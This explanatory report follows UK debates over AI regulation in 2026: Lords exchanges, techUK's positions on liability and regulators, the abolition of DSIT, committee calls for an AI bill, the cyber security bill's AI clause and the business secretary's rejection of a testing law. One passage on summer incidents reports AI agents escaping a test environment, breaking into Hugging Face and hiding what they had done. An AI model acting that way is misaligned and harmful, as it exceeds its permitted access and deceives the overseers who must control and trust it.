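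Other peers disagreed about the remedy. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles, but not creating a single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton thought more rules would favour large companies with compliance departments over small newcomers, a concern close to techUK's worry about market entry. Baroness Harding wanted a commission to study the moral and social questions first. Lloyd, replying for the government, said regulators understood their own sectors and consistency was not always the most important principle. Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, but Lloyd did not answer that part of his question.

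techUK does not appear to have published a reply to Holmes, and nobody mentioned it in the debate. Walker did appear before a committee that included Holmes in December 2025, for the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025), but the inquiry was about copyright. On one point the two sides may be closer than they seem. Holmes's AI Authority would do much the same job as the independent coordinating body that Holden had described in 2023, although she had not asked for statutory principles.

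Some speakers in June wanted the narrower law. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, asked why his own government had dropped its promise on the most powerful models. He pointed to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its dangerous capabilities, and said a less careful company might not do the same. Young instead took Mythos as proof that companies have a commercial reason to be safe, because Anthropic had given it to AISI for testing without any law requiring it. But one company's good conduct is weak evidence about the less careful companies that concerned Watson.

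By then the American reason for delaying the bill had also weakened. That week President Trump had set up a system for vetting new frontier models before release. Baroness Alexander said in the debate that it was compulsory, while Lord Taylor described it as voluntary.

The crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko concentrated on AISI, warning that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models and advise ministers and Parliament, but the bill had failed to win a place in the ballot that gives private members' bills time for debate. Lloyd replied that the government was proud of AISI, which had tested more than 30 models, and promised it the funding it needed. She did not respond to the proposal to make it a statutory body.

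## Summer to December 2026: new calls for a law and the government's refusal

Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) predicted that Andy Burnham would replace him within weeks. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported that Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. He abolished DSIT while appointing his cabinet, and The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026) confirmed this by the next morning. An enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds took over dealings with the technology industry, according to UKTN's *Burnham scraps DSIT despite industry backlash* (2026). Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister and began attending cabinet, but worked from the Cabinet Office.

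techUK had tried to stop this. The Financial Times reported the plan on 17 July, and that weekend techUK and the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, published an open letter to Burnham calling it "the wrong change at the wrong time". They valued DSIT as "a single front door" for the industry, in a phrase that Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup* quoted. They also warned that breaking up work such as AISI's "would slow momentum". In the passage that appears in ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*, techUK called the institute "world-leading" but used its old name, the AI Safety Institute, 17 months after the change.

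The letter shows that techUK valued AISI and wanted its work kept together. It is weak evidence that techUK wanted AISI to have a statutory footing, because techUK was worried about the move between departments, and a prime minister can usually move even a statutory body. Not everyone in the industry objected. Tim Flagg, who runs UKAI, another trade association, told ITPro that a "super-department" might sharpen the government's focus on AI, although he too feared distraction and delay.

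### techUK on Europe and on banks

The other techUK statements found from these months concern cooperation with the EU and the use of AI in finance. techUK's *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026), launched in Brussels on 10 September, is about the cost to business when British and European rules diverge. In it, techUK proposed an "AI assurance partnership" between AISI and the EU's AI Office, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). techUK also wanted mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts the other's checks.

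The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, while AISI tests models only when developers agree. The two bodies could share test methods without a new British law. But if techUK hoped that European officials would one day accept AISI's tests in place of their own, those officials would probably want assurance that developers could not refuse to be tested.

techUK wrote more about the risks of AI in a reply to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system. The board had drafted 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. techUK's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is undated, but it cites a press release of 10 June 2026. The board had said it did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, and techUK answered that the subject "deserves more attention than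 a footnote". Developers update frontier models every few weeks, techUK argued, while governance frameworks take years. It called this its "main area of concern" and asked the board to commit to reviewing the practices by a set date.

The reply also adds some detail to techUK's call for liability to be divided fairly. British financial rules make named senior managers personally accountable. techUK described a harmful decision made by a large model and carried out by a cloud application at a bank whose compliance team "approved a system they could not fully audit". Staff who buy AI for techUK's members called liability in such chains "increasingly unplaceable".

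techUK did not say who should pay. It suggested that insurers could help by setting premiums according to how well a company checks its AI, as some already do for cyber security. This would give the bank a reason to be careful. It would do less about a fault inside the model, because the insurer cannot price what the developer does not disclose.

### The human rights committee's bill

Over the summer, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted in ways their operators had not intended. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes a case in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. These incidents strengthened the argument for a law regulating AI developers.

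The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the first parliamentary report of the autumn on 14 September, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called for "a dedicated AI Bill" and a new regulator. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk, and punish organisations whose systems damage people's rights. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The report was mostly about issues other than frontier AI, and its proposals are much closer to Lord Holmes's bill than to the narrow one that Peter Kyle had planned.

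But the committee did want the law to cover developers. It said the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems", and that large companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. It argued that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

techUK's likely view of this bill can only be inferred from the three priorities on its policy page and its other submissions. The committee and techUK describe nearly the same liability problem, and the committee's rule would help a small firm that builds on a model it cannot inspect. techUK's view of the new regulator is harder to infer. In 2023 Katherine Holden preferred sector regulators to a single AI regulator, but techUK's later wording, "timely and expert institutional oversight", would fit either.

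The most likely conflict is over prior approval for high-risk activities, one of the remedies the committee considered. If permission to sell a product took six months, a large company could wait, but a ten-person firm with no other product might run out of money. techUK has asked for rules that do not keep such small firms out of the market. Much would depend on how many uses counted as high risk.

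### Ministers keep their options open

On 18 September The Guardian reported that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed under Starmer. If so, Burnham's ministers had no bill ready to introduce or cancel, and would have had to restart the work.

At first the government did not rule out a law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

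Narayan was more dismissive at the Labour conference. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban.

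Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not affect models that companies train in the United States and sell to British customers. Narayan's argument also depends on copyright rules that techUK wanted to loosen. If ministers had loosened them, they would have lost one of their reasons for saying a frontier AI bill was unnecessary.

By 12 October, when Rough's briefing came out, the government had still not introduced the kind of law Labour had promised. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers power to make some regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power.

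### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The same day, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for services such as energy, could better protect those services.

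A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to that bill. The amendment was meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Critics thought the amendment went much further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, since a government may need wide powers to investigate an incident properly. But they leave open whether ministers could use the powers only after an incident,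 and the later regulations would settle much of that question.

Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the clause could bring the model's developer under the bill as a "critical supplier", wherever the developer is based. Peers had been unsure whether the bill covered AI at all. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron had tabled an amendment in August to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots.

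This test differs from the one in Labour's promise. The clause might cover a modest model that helps to run a power station but exclude the most powerful model in the world if no essential service used it. It could therefore give the government some of the powers Kyle had wanted, but over a different group of developers, determined by what their customers do.

Smith also objected to the timing. The government had added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she thought Monday 26 October was probably Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament on 28 November, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) appeared.

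No techUK statement about the clause has been found, but eight months earlier techUK had set out its view of the rest of the bill in its *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Several of its objections would also apply to the clause.

techUK thought the term "critical supplier" should cover only a supplier without which the customer could no longer operate. If an energy company uses a language model to summarise meetings, staff can take notes instead when the model fails, so the model's developer is not critical by techUK's test. If the company uses the same model to balance supply and demand on the grid, the developer might be critical. The developer may not know how its customer uses the model, so it could not easily tell whether the law applied to it.

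techUK also complained that up to 14 regulators could oversee one service under the bill, and asked for a single lead regulator. An AI developer is a good example of the problem, since it may sell one model to power companies, hospitals and water companies. On ministers' powers to give orders for reasons of national security, techUK wanted objective wording, clearer safeguards and robust oversight. It would presumably want the same for a power to inspect a model.

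The promised consultation would partly meet techUK's wishes. But techUK had asked for the bill to make consultation mandatory, which is safer for companies than a minister's promise. It had also criticised the bill for leaving so much detail to later regulations.

That criticism is in tension with techUK's reply to the Financial Stability Board. If frontier models change every few weeks, an Act that fixes the details will soon be out of date, and regulations are easier to change. techUK could reasonably answer that Parliament should set the limits of the power and let ministers update the technical standards within them.

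In 2025, techUK objected to "late-stage" amendments on copyright, and the same objection would apply to this procedure. The comparison is imperfect, because rules on AI-enabled attacks fit more naturally in a cyber security bill than copyright rules did in a data bill. But companies still had little time to study a clause that might bring them under the law for the first time.

### Reynolds rules out a testing law

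On 18 November, Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the second parliamentary report of the autumn to call for legislation. It covered gaps in access to models, incident reporting, and the power to halt deployment.

AISI still depended on companies for access and could not stop a release. If companies have no duty to report accidents, the government may learn of one only when a company or a victim discloses it.

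techUK's cyber briefing suggests where it would look for problems. It wanted a single portal for reporting incidents, and a clear threshold, because a duty to report anything "capable of" causing serious harm could cover every phishing email. Its concern about safeguards on ministers' orders would apply with more force to an order to switch off a model on which thousands of businesses relied.

On 6 December Reynolds rejected an AI law, saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that he told the BBC Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step. He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and he thought having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. That week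 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

Smith cited a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU had a binding law on general-purpose models and Britain did not, so the difference gives Reynolds some support. But the difference is only four percentage points, other European rules may explain part of it, and the figures combine short delays with models that were never released in those markets. They are not evidence that a narrow British testing law would cut the country off from new models.

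Officials also feared that a new regulator might cause AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to Constantin, who cited The Guardian. This is the stronger argument, because early access helps AISI learn what the tools can do before criminals have them. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, and the British market gives it some leverage, but a condition of sale applies only when a company wants to sell there. A developer could release its model in America first and submit it to AISI months later, before the British launch. Under the voluntary arrangement, AISI can sometimes see a model before it is released anywhere. A law might therefore guarantee that AISI sees every model sold in Britain, but delay its access to some of them.

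Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping AISI's research separate from the body that enforced the law, as the Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2024. Companies might still fear fines based on AISI's findings.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the October clause. If Smith described it correctly, Reynolds's own government was asking for power to make foreign developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The clause is tied to essential services and does not require testing before every release, so ministers could support it and still oppose a general duty. But a developer that would leave Britain over a general duty might also object to the clause.

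The refusal would have mixed results for techUK's members. Those that build products on American models would keep their suppliers and face no new barrier to entry, which fits techUK's third priority. But the bank in techUK's example would still be answerable for a decision made by a model it could not fully audit.
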